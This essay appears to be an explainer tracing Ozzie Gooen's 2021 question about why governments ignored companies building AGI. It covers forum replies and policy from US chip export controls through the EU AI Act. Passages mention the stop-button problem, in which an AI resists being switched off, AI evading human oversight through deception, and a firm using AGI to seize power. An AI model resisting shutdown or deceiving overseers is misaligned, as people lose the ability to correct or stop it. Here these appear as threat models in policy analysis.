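# Why governments did not seem to mind companies trying to build AGI: Ozzie Gooen's 2021 question and what followed

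## December 2021: the question and the situation it described

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Nobody had built one in 2021. AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, classed all the leading applications of the day as narrow AI, meaning systems that excel at specific tasks. It added that many researchers were seeking something more general. AGI is a loose term, and heavy use has not made it more precise, according to Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*

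Three related terms come up often in this debate. Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Transformative AI is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its abilities. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

By 2021 several companies said openly that they were trying to build AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said it would attempt to build it directly. People usually mentioned DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014, alongside OpenAI. Kerry Vaughan, in a Twitter thread reproduced in *Slowing down AI progress is an underexplored alignment strategy*, named those two as the AGI labs that seemed to be advancing the field most. Anthropic, a new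 company with many former OpenAI people, had raised $124 million with few staff and no public product.

On 23 December 2021 Ozzie Gooen, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, asked why governments did not seem to mind that companies were openly trying to build AGI. (Effective altruists try to find and do what helps others most, and some of them work on risks from AI.) He first asked on Facebook, then posted a fuller version, *Why don't governments seem to mind that companies are explicitly trying to make AGIs?* (Gooen, 2021), on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, and on LessWrong, a forum with an overlapping readership. Some people have credited the question to Wei Dai, another writer in those circles, but the EA Forum copy carries Gooen's name. He described the post as quickly written and uncertain, and himself as an amateur on government and AI policy.

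### The argument

Gooen started from an idea in the existing literature on AGI that if one firm got far enough ahead, it might be able to write bots that talk some people into almost anything, hack into government weapons systems, dominate vital parts of the economy, and interrupt everyone else's efforts to build AGI. The last of these powers is important because a firm that can stop its rivals can keep its lead, and those rivals might include governments.

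He then imagined a company announcing that it was building the means to hack and modify any computer on the planet, or a private nuclear arsenal. He expected either announcement to draw attention. But companies that said they were trying to build AGI got "crickets", and governments treated them like any other exciting AI company.

Gooen thought that ten years earlier, officials could probably have been excused for not knowing about the idea. Since then, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had become a *New York Times* bestseller, hundreds of other books on the dangers of AI had followed, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates had both spoken about it in public. Gooen wrote that this should be one of the easiest social issues for someone technically savvy to find. That seems right, but it shows only that officials could have come across the argument, and plenty of bestsellers contain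 ideas that no government acts on. Gooen guessed that officials had heard the companies talk about AGI and taken it for overconfident marketing-speak.

The danger Gooen had in mind was mainly a seizure of power, though he mentioned alignment failures in passing. The distinction matters a lot for a question about governments. Officials would have to accept a fairly unusual theory, that machines may pursue goals their makers never chose, before they feared an alignment failure. They could fear a seizure of power just by believing that the product will work as advertised and that its owner might use it. States have worried about private subjects becoming too powerful for a very long time.

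### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

The post's most vivid comparison, a company with a private nuclear arsenal, doesn't hold up very well. Everyone knows that nuclear weapons work. The law also forbids companies to own them, so an official who heard the announcement would know what was wrong with it and whom to call. By contrast, no AGI existed, nobody could show that the companies' methods would lead to one, and no law forbade trying. David Manheim commented on the post that when the FBI or the National Security Agency (NSA) notices something, it can only enforce existing laws. The post's example of a company with a universal hacking tool is somewhat closer to AGI because that company sells software, but breaking into other people's computers is also a crime.

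The intuition depends on the example. If a company announced that it was building an antigravity weapon, most governments would do nothing and nobody would call them negligent. So the comparison assumes that officials had reason to think AGI would work, which is the point in dispute.

A threat can still deserve attention when it is unlikely. Police would investigate even a one-in-ten chance of a private nuclear arsenal. According to Gooen, many effective altruists thought the companies had a legitimate chance of success within 10 to 50 years, while most of the rest of the world was very sceptical. Governments' silence was strange to anyone who shared the effective altruists' view.

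Greg Colbourn, another commenter, made a comparison that fits better because it includes the uncertainty. He cited an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent effective altruist, of more than a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, and asked what people should do if they heard that aliens had the same chance of landing within 15 years. He thought they should surely prepare as hard as they could. Manheim still expected that, even with reliable data that aliens would arrive in ten years, governments would respond by fighting about it and commissioning studies.

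### What minding would look like

The most useful question in the thread came from Peter Wildeford on 24 December. What, he asked, would it look like if the US government *was* minding? Without an answer, "governments don't seem to mind" is a mood, and no evidence could count against it. Gooen replied within hours that he could imagine seeing a whole lot, and gave six signs:

- Politicians talk about AGI in public.
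- Staff of the CIA or the NSA turn up at meetups and conferences on AGI and ask a lot of questions.
- Government security or military professionals engage with the companies working on AGI, and with the people who worry about it.
- Early legislation singles out AGI, or similar issues with general-purpose AI.
- Government agencies write reports that go into detail on possible scenarios.
- Government organisations, secret or public, hire promising AGI specialists, both technical people and policy people.

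Every item here is a form of attention. A government could meet all six without stopping or slowing any company's work on AGI, since even the legislation could turn out to be friendly to the companies. The list is therefore a fair test of whether governments had noticed, but it is a poor guide to whether they would do anything.

Outsiders can also check only part of what governments do. Speeches, bills and published reports are on the record, but an intelligence officer may attend a conference without saying who they work for. Gooen granted that secret programmes might exist. In the comments, Charles Guthmann said he didn't think it unlikely that the NSA or the CIA had one, and suggested that someone might find out by tracing where every AI graduate in the country worked.

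### What governments were doing about AI in 2021

Judging by the public evidence, Gooen was roughly right about 2021, with one large exception in Britain. Governments were active on AI. Haydn Belfield, whom Gooen described as working directly in the field, thought they were about as interested in it as in clean technology and satellites, and more interested than in lab-grown meat. They wanted to win at AI and to keep existing applications from hurting people, but they mostly did not work on AGI. *On the Long Term Importance of Current AI Policy*, a Future of Life Institute interview with the policy specialists Nicolas Moës and Jared Brown, included among its closing points that very few people in government, politics or policy circles cared about AGI safety.

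The main US document of the year was the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan body of 15 technologists, security professionals, executives and academics. The commissioners approved it in March. They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* said that America was not ready to defend itself or to compete in the AI era.

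NSCAI's draft of January 2021 included a paragraph on AGI under the heading "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commissioners explained the term and predicted that success would have an enormous economic, social and security impact. They judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", and concluded that the United States should not shy away from working towards the goal. A footnote cited two press articles about companies pursuing AGI, one with OpenAI in its title, so the commission's staff knew that companies were trying to build it. The paragraph does not describe those companies as a danger.

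The heading and the opening sentence also appear in the final report, in NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, but on the web page a "More Details" link follows them, which may be why Guthmann missed the passage. He searched the report for AGI while the thread was running and had hopes for a section on adversarial AI, but found nothing. Another commenter, Evan Murphy, checked ai.gov, the federal government's AI website, and reported that it never used the term "AGI". A single paragraph in a commission's report falls far short of the detailed scenarios on Gooen's list.

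The European Union was further along with legislation. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council of the EU's progress report of 22 November, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), lists the Act's aims as safe AI systems that respect fundamental rights, legal certainty for investors, better enforcement of existing law, and a single market for trustworthy applications. The term AGI does not appear in the report. The proposal sorted AI by use, banning a few practices, such as social scoring, and setting requirements for a list of high-risk uses.

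A system with no particular use fits badly into a scheme like that, so in November the Slovenian presidency of the Council added a title on "general purpose AI". This is a much more modest category than AGI. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes a recital that gives speech recognition and translation as examples. Under the new text, whoever specified a purpose for such a system and put it on the market for that purpose would count as the provider and carry the duties. If a recruitment firm turned a general language model into a tool for sorting job applicants, the firm would be responsible for it, not the company that built the model. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* describes the change as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. The presidency also exempted systems used solely for research and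 development, which would cover an AGI project as long as it stayed in the laboratory.

A month before Gooen asked for legislation that specifically addresses general-purpose AI, European negotiators had drafted some, largely to exempt its makers from regulation.

In the same January draft, NSCAI described China from a rival's perspective. Citing China's 2017 national AI development plan, it wrote that the state backed "national champion" firms, including Huawei, Baidu and Tencent, to lead at home, support military and security programmes, and capture markets abroad. AGI was not part of this description. Gooen's worry also applies poorly to China, because he imagined a private firm outgrowing the state, whereas the commissioners thought Chinese law made it nearly impossible for a company even to shield its data from the authorities.

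Britain is the exception. The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), presented to Parliament in September, discusses AGI by name in two places. Ministers acknowledged that AGI might seem like science fiction, and that the promises of AI researchers had stayed "about 20 years away" since the 1950s. They nonetheless took "the firm stance" that government should take the possibility of AGI seriously, and wrote that they did the same for the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI. They also planned for the Office for AI to coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Officials would work with the defence and security services and with leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks. Central government would consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

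This was three months before Gooen made his claim, so it contradicts the unqualified version and supports his admission that he was surely missing a lot. It is weaker evidence against the version he cared about, because ministers named the risk of non-aligned AGI, a system that fails to do what people want, but not the risk that a company would get AGI to work and use it to take power. The strategy presents DeepMind, the obvious British candidate for such a company, as a national success story, with a special feature on AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Ministers scheduled the work on catastrophic risks for the next 12 months "and beyond", and in the foreword they promised the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world. None of the ten actions they listed for governing AI required anything of a company that was trying to build AGI.

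## The explanations offered in 2021 and 2022

Gooen and the people who answered him offered half a dozen explanations for governments' lack of concern, and a related argument on LessWrong in 2022 about dangerous virus research supplied another. These were guesses from outside government, and apart from one reference to an interview with Barack Obama, nobody in the EA Forum thread cited an official's account of why governments did so little. Later events can still test the explanations, because they have different implications for what governments would do once AI improved.

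### Officials did not believe the companies

A commenter called aogara, who studied computer science and worked in data science, made the best case for Gooen's own guess that officials took talk of AGI for hype. The commenter said that nobody they had met outside effective altruism seriously believed superintelligent computers could take over the world within decades. They thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was cool but not a sign of a coming takeover. Investors seemed to aogara to agree, since DeepMind's valuation in 2014 was only $400 million.

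Programmers elsewhere said much the same. The post drew about 100 more comments on Reddit and Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and Gooen reported that commenters on Hacker News mostly thought AGI was a pipe dream. An official who asked around for technical advice would probably have heard the same. Evan Murphy objected that Stephen Hawking and the signatories of a 2015 open letter, among others, had warned about advanced AI. That's a fair correction, but a list of famous people who worry doesn't show what most specialists think. aogara later offered Anthropic's $124 million as a counterexample to the point about investors. Gooen replied that most of the money came from people close to effective altruism, which makes it poor evidence of what ordinary investors believed.

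Jackson Wagner compared AGI with other grand corporate plans. SpaceX wanted to settle Mars, cryptocurrency projects wanted to replace national currencies, and fusion companies had raised billions of dollars to make energy almost free. Wagner thought governments were surprisingly quiet about all of them. Another commenter, Taymon, disagreed, saying that governments take SpaceX's ordinary business seriously, as they do cryptocurrency where it touches tax evasion, capital controls and investor protection. They ignore the parts that probably won't happen, such as the Mars colony or the end of the dollar. Taymon suspected that nobody wanted to look stupid by believing in fusion again after so many failures.

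Taymon's version fits AI policy in 2021 very well. European officials were writing rules for recruitment software and other existing uses of AI, and did not address the companies' ultimate aim of building AGI. If disbelief kept officials from addressing AGI, impressive AI systems should change their minds, and they should start to talk about AGI soon after they can use a system that looks like a step towards it.

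But the fourth item on Wagner's list doesn't fit this explanation. Governments were doing little to prepare for the next pandemic, even though Covid had just shown everyone the danger and the measures he had in mind, such as better ventilation and vaccines made in advance, needed no risky breakthrough. Taymon put this down to "straight-up government incompetence". So governments can fail to act on a danger that they fully believe in, and disbelief can't fully explain their inaction on AGI.

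### Other business, and the cost of raising the subject

A LessWrong commenter suggested that governments were more worried about other things, and in December 2021 Covid and the economy were obvious candidates. Charles Guthmann thought the kind of people in power mattered too, and asked how many military leaders knew what Python, a common programming language, was. At the start of the 117th Congress, in 2021, the average House member was 58.4 years old and the average senator 64.3, and most came from politics, business or law. Gooen replied that government has many departments with different levels of autonomy, and that he could easily imagine a special group in the military or the intelligence agencies spending a lot of time around AGI events, though he had no evidence of one.

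Age and training are probably a weak explanation. Elderly lawyers also pass laws on medicines and nuclear power, relying on advisers. A crowded agenda is more plausible, and it would keep governments from addressing AGI until something forced them to, such as an accident or a product that millions of voters use.

The commenter fjcl offered a reason why even officials who understood the issue would stay quiet. Concern about AGI lay outside the Overton window, the range of opinions that people in politics can voice without seeming extreme. Many people in AI policy also regarded talk of existential risk as a harmful distraction. Anyone who raised concerns about AGI risked seeming eccentric and, worse, seeming to work against the public interest.

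Gooen replied only to fix a broken link. fjcl's idea is hard to check, since private worry leaves no record. If fjcl was right, official attention would stay low and then jump once a few respected people had spoken and made it safe for others to follow, rather than grow smoothly with the abilities of AI systems. Gooen had separate reasons to think that government inattention, particularly in the United States, could change dramatically and quickly.

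### Elections, distance and money

Mjreard, another commenter, thought that reasonable people in government could already see the case for concern but found it very hard to make it a priority. To do any good, they have to make allies and win the next election, and their voters and allies think even less about the long term than they do. Superintelligence sounded like dinner-party conversation that could sell books but gave no one a reason to act.

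Haydn Belfield put more weight on how far away transformative AI was. He wrote that it was several decades off and that governments plan badly over such periods. He expected them to pay more attention as it came closer, as they had with nuclear weapons, biotechnology and cryptography. Greg Colbourn objected to the word "several". The median forecast was three to four decades, which he would call "a few", and he thought the wording mattered because most people would expect to live that long.

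Colbourn's other figure, a chance of more than 10% by 2036, can seem small to a politician thinking one term at a time. If the chance is exactly 10% over 15 years and the same each year, the yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)^15 = 0.9, so p is about 0.7%. Over a president's four-year term, the chance is 1 − 0.9^(4/15), or about 2.8%. Over a House member's two-year term, it is about 1.4%. A president who did nothing would have about a 97% chance of leaving office before transformative AI arrived. A president who did a great deal would have used up money and political favours, and would probably have nothing to show the voters.

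The constant rate is a simplification. If progress builds on itself, more of the chance falls in the later years and the first term's share is smaller. For society as a whole, 2.8% is a large chance of such an upheaval. The politician's excuse also weakens quickly as forecasts shorten. An even chance of AGI within five years would mean about a 43% chance within a single four-year term. So if governments were not acting because AGI seemed far off, they should act late rather than never. David Manheim was more pessimistic. He thought that governments had trouble responding to anything more than a few years away, and that even nearer events had to be effectively certain, in which case 43% might not be enough.

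Elections also can't explain the silence of intelligence officers and career civil servants, who don't stand in them.

One LessWrong answer described an economic incentive. A government might see an AI company as a source of well-paid jobs, more income tax revenue, more spending, and perhaps some corporation tax if the company hadn't moved its profits offshore. It would be pleased if it wasn't looking for a downside. As AGI gets closer, the distance to it explains less of governments' indifference, but this incentive gets stronger because a more capable AI industry is worth more. A government could therefore become very interested in AGI and still not want to slow anyone down.

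### Noticing without the power to act

Manheim thought Gooen's most critical mistake was to model government as a single coherent actor. Gooen answered that having many actors made the silence worse, since many departments could have done something and none seemed to have acted publicly. Manheim replied that agencies are not free to act independently. If the Defense Department notices something about an AI company, it is "really, really" not allowed to respond publicly in a way that looks like interference in business or domestic policy. Unlike the FBI and the NSA, the Federal Trade Commission can write rules for companies, and it was already drafting some for particular applications of AI. Congress could do more, but Manheim considered it fundamentally broken.

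He did not see all of this as a fault. He thought a liberal state differs from a dictatorship in that its agencies do not publicly monitor individual companies and impose new regulations on them.

Gooen found Manheim's answer good to know and "kind of depressing". It explains how officials could show most of Gooen's six signs of concern and still leave the companies alone. If Manheim was right, attention would spread inside agencies well before they acted, and they would act first where they already had the power to, as with the US export controls on AI chips in October 2022. But his argument is mostly about the United States. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass the laws it wants, yet Britain had written about AGI and did not propose any laws on it. Manheim also did not explain why no American agency asked for the powers it lacked.

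### Secret work, or faith in the off switch

Derek Shiller wondered whether governments really were unconcerned. He expected intelligence agencies to be keeping some track of what foreign organisations could do, and thought they might well be tracking domestic ones too. He said that if officials thought a company was six months from transformative AI, they could nationalise it or shut it down. Gooen agreed in theory, but expected that in practice one part of government would see perhaps a 5% chance that transformative AI was six months away, and the parts that could act on this wouldn't.

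This is a serious weakness in any plan to step in at the last moment, because the plan depends on someone recognizing that moment.

The commenter hrosspet thought officials might be counting on force without having asked whether it would work. Governments had shut down successful digital currencies before Bitcoin, and might assume they could also shut down the servers running an AGI. They would be overlooking what people in AI safety call the stop button problem. An AI system that pursues a goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The ambitious company in Gooen's scenario would have a similar reason to resist and, if it could hack into weapons systems, perhaps the means. Since police can walk into a data centre, an official in 2021 could reasonably have found this far-fetched.

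The idea that governments were working in secret is almost impossible to disprove. The idea that officials rely on being able to switch AI systems off is easier to test, because those officials should worry more as the systems get better at hacking, or if systems start to resist shutdown in experiments.

### No single winner

Some of the first people to answer Gooen thought AGI would roll out gradually and give no company a dominant advantage. aogara similarly expected a steady acceleration through the century without a clear point of takeoff. Effects such as the automation of most work might take a century or more to appear. Governments could then treat AGI companies like companies in any other industry and add rules to address one harm at a time.

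Gooen replied that this was very uncertain. He would be "very hesitant to put over a 70% chance" on one or a few of these companies gaining a serious advantage, and on their general-purpose capabilities bringing significant global power. Taken literally, 70% is an upper limit, and his actual estimate might have been much lower. But his conclusion doesn't depend on a high probability. He argued that because AGI is general-purpose, it is difficult to be sure that a company can make it without creating some sort of international security issue.

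Gradual arrival might also have justified governments' calm, but that doesn't mean it explains why they were calm. When the NSCAI commissioners played down AGI, they said it was distant and uncertain.

### Civilizational adequacy

Many people on LessWrong held the broader view that governments handle problems of this sort badly even when the danger is plain and somebody has told them what to do. The vocabulary for this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, and his short book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), on where and how civilisations get stuck. Civilizational adequacy is how far one can rely on a society's institutions to handle a problem that they could in principle solve. The concept builds on the idea that nobody can expect to find easy money in an efficient market, because somebody else has already taken it. Yudkowsky generalised this to guess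 where society will or won't be effective at something that people widely want. One of his examples of inadequacy is the policy of the Bank of Japan, which highly regarded economists had criticised in print.

Yudkowsky sorted the causes into three kinds. The people who make a decision may not be the ones who benefit from it. Some people may know things that others can't verify (asymmetric information). "Above all", a society may be stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, even though a different equilibrium would be better for them.

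These headings cover much of what the EA Forum commenters had said about AGI: caution hurts politicians now but benefits later generations, companies know more about their systems than officials do, and each official keeps quiet because the others do. The idea is so broad that almost any failure looks like inadequacy afterwards, which makes it a bit hard to test. But it does imply one pessimistic prediction, that better evidence of danger won't help very much.

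### The gain-of-function argument

In 2022 people on LessWrong tested that prediction against virus research. The argument began in April, when Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, criticized a plan he had heard at least a dozen people seriously propose, that the first team to build safe AGI should use it to shut down everyone else's AGI projects by force. Critch thought the plan wrongly assumed that technologists had to do everything themselves. He wrote that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI. It can demonstrate them to "neutral-but-influential outsiders" who had not believed in them, and who can then start to help with regulation.

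John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered by comparing AI to gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more transmissible or more harmful in order to study them. He said the world had not banned this research, and not for lack of regulatory ideas or scary demonstrations. He asked how a company's demonstration of AI would then lead the world's governments to jointly prevent dangerous AI. Wentworth granted that the analogy wasn't great, but he thought the differences made AI the harder case. People know what plagues look like, whereas the central problems with AI are hard to notice, and gain-of-function research, unlike AI, has no giant economic incentive behind it.

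Nate Soares (2022) gave the fullest version in October, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*. In early 2021 he had advised effective altruists to do everything they could to make government sane about biological risk, as a practice run for AI. The pandemic had killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, and by his account the only people behind gain-of-function research were half a dozen researchers who thought it was cool and might be helpful. He argued that if the world couldn't coordinate on a ban under those conditions, it wouldn't manage the much harder case of AI. He wrote that despite "valiant effort", the campaigners had achieved approximately nothing, and the government was still funding the research.

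In December, Katja Grace (2022) argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who feared advanced AI should at least consider ways to stop anyone building it, and the dispute resumed in the comments. Critch complained that LessWrong readers cheered any argument that outsiders were dumb or untrustworthy. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Wentworth had asked a good question that nobody had answered. He wanted a model that explained why governments were funding gain-of-function research and also predicted that they would react helpfully to AGI. He could think of two. One was that hardly anyone near government was working to defund the virus experiments, while people would work hard on AGI, though that difference would itself need explaining. The other was that these outcomes were mostly luck, in which case people should collect more cases and work out how often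 governments succeed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had already made a similar point in reply to Soares. He argued that government is big and diverse enough to be competent at one thing and incompetent at something easier, so Covid was just one example. He suggested this might leave a 10% hope. He and others proposed cases where governments had done better, including the Y2K computer repairs, the bans on chemical weapons and on CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer), and the slow spread of nuclear weapons. The commenter Mau thought that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because states want the weapons so much more. If he was right, governments have done fairly well at something harder than the ban they failed to achieve.

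The successful cases are not very reassuring about AGI, though. Kaj Sotala recalled that Anders Sandberg had looked into past bans and found that it was easy to ban something as long as nobody really wanted it. Chemical weapons are not very effective in modern warfare, and industry could replace CFCs with equally good substitutes, but plenty of people want AGI. Nuclear weapons are the better precedent, but two superpowers shared an interest in denying them to everyone else and had the leverage to do it.

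A commenter on Grace's essay thought the analogy failed because pathogens threaten people more than they threaten states. The commenter argued that Covid was terrible for people but mostly left governments relatively stronger, so a government concerned for its own power had little reason to fear virus research and much more reason to fear AI. Others had already disputed that premise, arguing that Covid had strained the politics and economies of both the United States and China and that a deadlier disease would do worse. Even a government that feared AI would not necessarily respond helpfully. Jacob Cannell noted in reply to Soares that Western governments fast-tracked the atomic bomb once scientists convinced them it was feasible.

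Another objection was that officials may not have seen Covid as a warning about laboratories, because they believed the virus had come from animals. Rob Bensinger answered that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses as well as engineered ones. I think this was the pessimists' strongest point, because it doesn't depend on where Covid came from.

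US policy on gain-of-function research has moved back and forth. The commenter Vaniver pointed out that the United States had stopped funding the research in 2014, after an uproar in 2011, and later let the moratorium lapse. A 2021 Senate bill would have made the moratorium permanent and cut off federal money to any institution that did such work, but it stalled. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, still described the research as "largely unfettered" around the world, but added in a note that, as of August 2025, the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it with public money.

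That removes part of Byrnes's puzzle, at least for one country, and makes "approximately nothing" look premature. It does less to support Critch, because the shift came about five years after the pandemic began and *Will there be warning shots?* reports little to no global coordination, which is what Wentworth had asked about. The method also doesn't carry over to AI. It works because governments often fund the laboratories that do this work and can restrain them by withdrawing the money, whereas AGI companies are funded by investors and a government would have to prohibit some of what they do.

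## October 2022 to 2024: governments begin to act

The first big measure came on 7 October 2022, several weeks before the release of ChatGPT, when the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips. Developers train large AI models on thousands of these chips at once, so a country that can't get them will find it hard to build AGI, however good its researchers are.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out rules that required exporters to get a licence to send items to a Chinese supercomputer, or to a factory in China that made chips beyond a certain level of sophistication. If a Chinese company owned the factory, officials would presume against granting the licence. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

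Officials gave military and human rights reasons for the controls and did not mention AGI. They said China was using advanced computing to produce weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens, and that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. At a briefing six days later, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), the bureau tied the controls to national security adviser Jake Sullivan's aim to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies.

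This was the only government measure between 2022 and 2024 that could physically prevent someone from training a very large model. It applied to a rival state, not to the American companies Gooen had asked about. The bureau acted under a 2018 law and so needed no new legislation from Congress, as David Manheim's argument would suggest.

### Eight promises

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought the announcement was notable because it explicitly targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

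The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises by the companies. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, and study risks to society. The eighth promise was to develop frontier AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, so the government was asking the companies to keep building.

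Most of this concerned uses and misuse. But the companies also agreed to pay attention to whether a model could copy itself, a worry about losing control of AI. Where the promises mentioned particular models, they covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. The White House called the promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies that had signed by then had kept them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, or 8 of a possible 48 points in total, and 11 companies scored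 zero.

These scores measure disclosure, and a company with excellent security has good reasons not to describe it. Some signatories also hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The more damaging finding is that nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises. Eighteen months later, outsiders still couldn't tell whether most companies had changed anything because of the promises.

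### Biden's order and the 10^26 line

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), the first American measure that placed duties on the companies themselves. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, and it gives three examples of such tasks. The first two, helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction and automating cyberattacks, are forms of misuse. The third, "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation", is close to what alignment researchers fear.

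The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" such models. This was the closest the US government came to answering Gooen's question, because a company that openly planned to train such a model now had to tell officials.

Until the department worked out a better definition, the duty applied to models whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, exceeded 10^26. That general threshold was about 320 times the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimates six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training. With about 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that comes to 3.14 × 10^23 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such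 as DNA, Biden set the threshold at 10^23 operations, slightly less than a third of GPT-3's total.

The order also required anyone with a cluster of closely networked machines capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size could repeat GPT-3's training in 52 minutes and reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. Real clusters run slower, but officials would have learned where almost any serious attempt at a frontier model could take place.

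A company above the threshold had to keep the government informed about its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how it protected them, and the results of its red-teaming. It did not need permission, and under these provisions no test result required it to stop. If its tests showed that a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it had to report this but could continue training.

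### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one possible cause.

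This would have been extraordinary in December 2021, when a single British strategy paper was the main public evidence that any government thought about alignment. But the declaration had little practical content. The countries encouraged developers to be open about their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, promised research, cooperation and another meeting, and endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation. The declaration did not mention AGI, and it placed no duty on companies trying to build it.

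Britain set up an AI Safety Institute at the same time. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described its mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced models for their usefulness to criminals, their effects on society, the strength of their safeguards, and abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. They might also track how far AI systems could help create more powerful ones. Officials could study this possible path to AGI even if no company's current product was harmful.

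Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, touched on Gooen's fear when she wrote in the foreword that AI systems could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few". But the institute was "not a regulator" and took no responsibility for decisions to release a model. If its testers found something alarming, they could tell ministers and the company.

Following Biden's order, the US government created its own AI safety institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Government testers would get access to major new models before and after release, and planned to suggest safety improvements (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI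 Safety Institute*).

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's final AI Act of June 2024 dropped the Slovenian presidency's plan to exempt the makers of general-purpose models. All of them must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document their models, unless they release them openly under a free licence and the models pose no "systemic risk". Makers of models that pose systemic risk must do much more.

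According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is about 32 times the computation used to train GPT-3, and a tenth of the American threshold. Training a model of that size cost tens of millions of euros, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, and only a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its impact is equivalent.

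Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. Unless this argument succeeds, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the provider to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. A company that does this work can plan, start and finish a training run far above 10^25 operations without asking anyone's permission.

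European officials did gain the power to demand information, evaluate a model themselves, require changes, and recall the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At the end of 2024 officials could not yet use these powers, because the providers' duties would start only in August 2025.

The EU's AI Act generally does not cover research and development until a model goes on the market, though the Commission reads some duties as starting earlier, including notification and the assessment of risks that stem from development itself. *Recital 110* lists problems of control and alignment, models that copy themselves, and models that train other models, so European lawmakers were considering the dangers of very advanced AI as well as the misuse of chatbots. But the rules cover companies that supply models in the EU. The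 company Gooen had described, which kept its best model in an American laboratory and used it there to gain power over everyone else, would probably fall outside them.

### What changed officials' minds?

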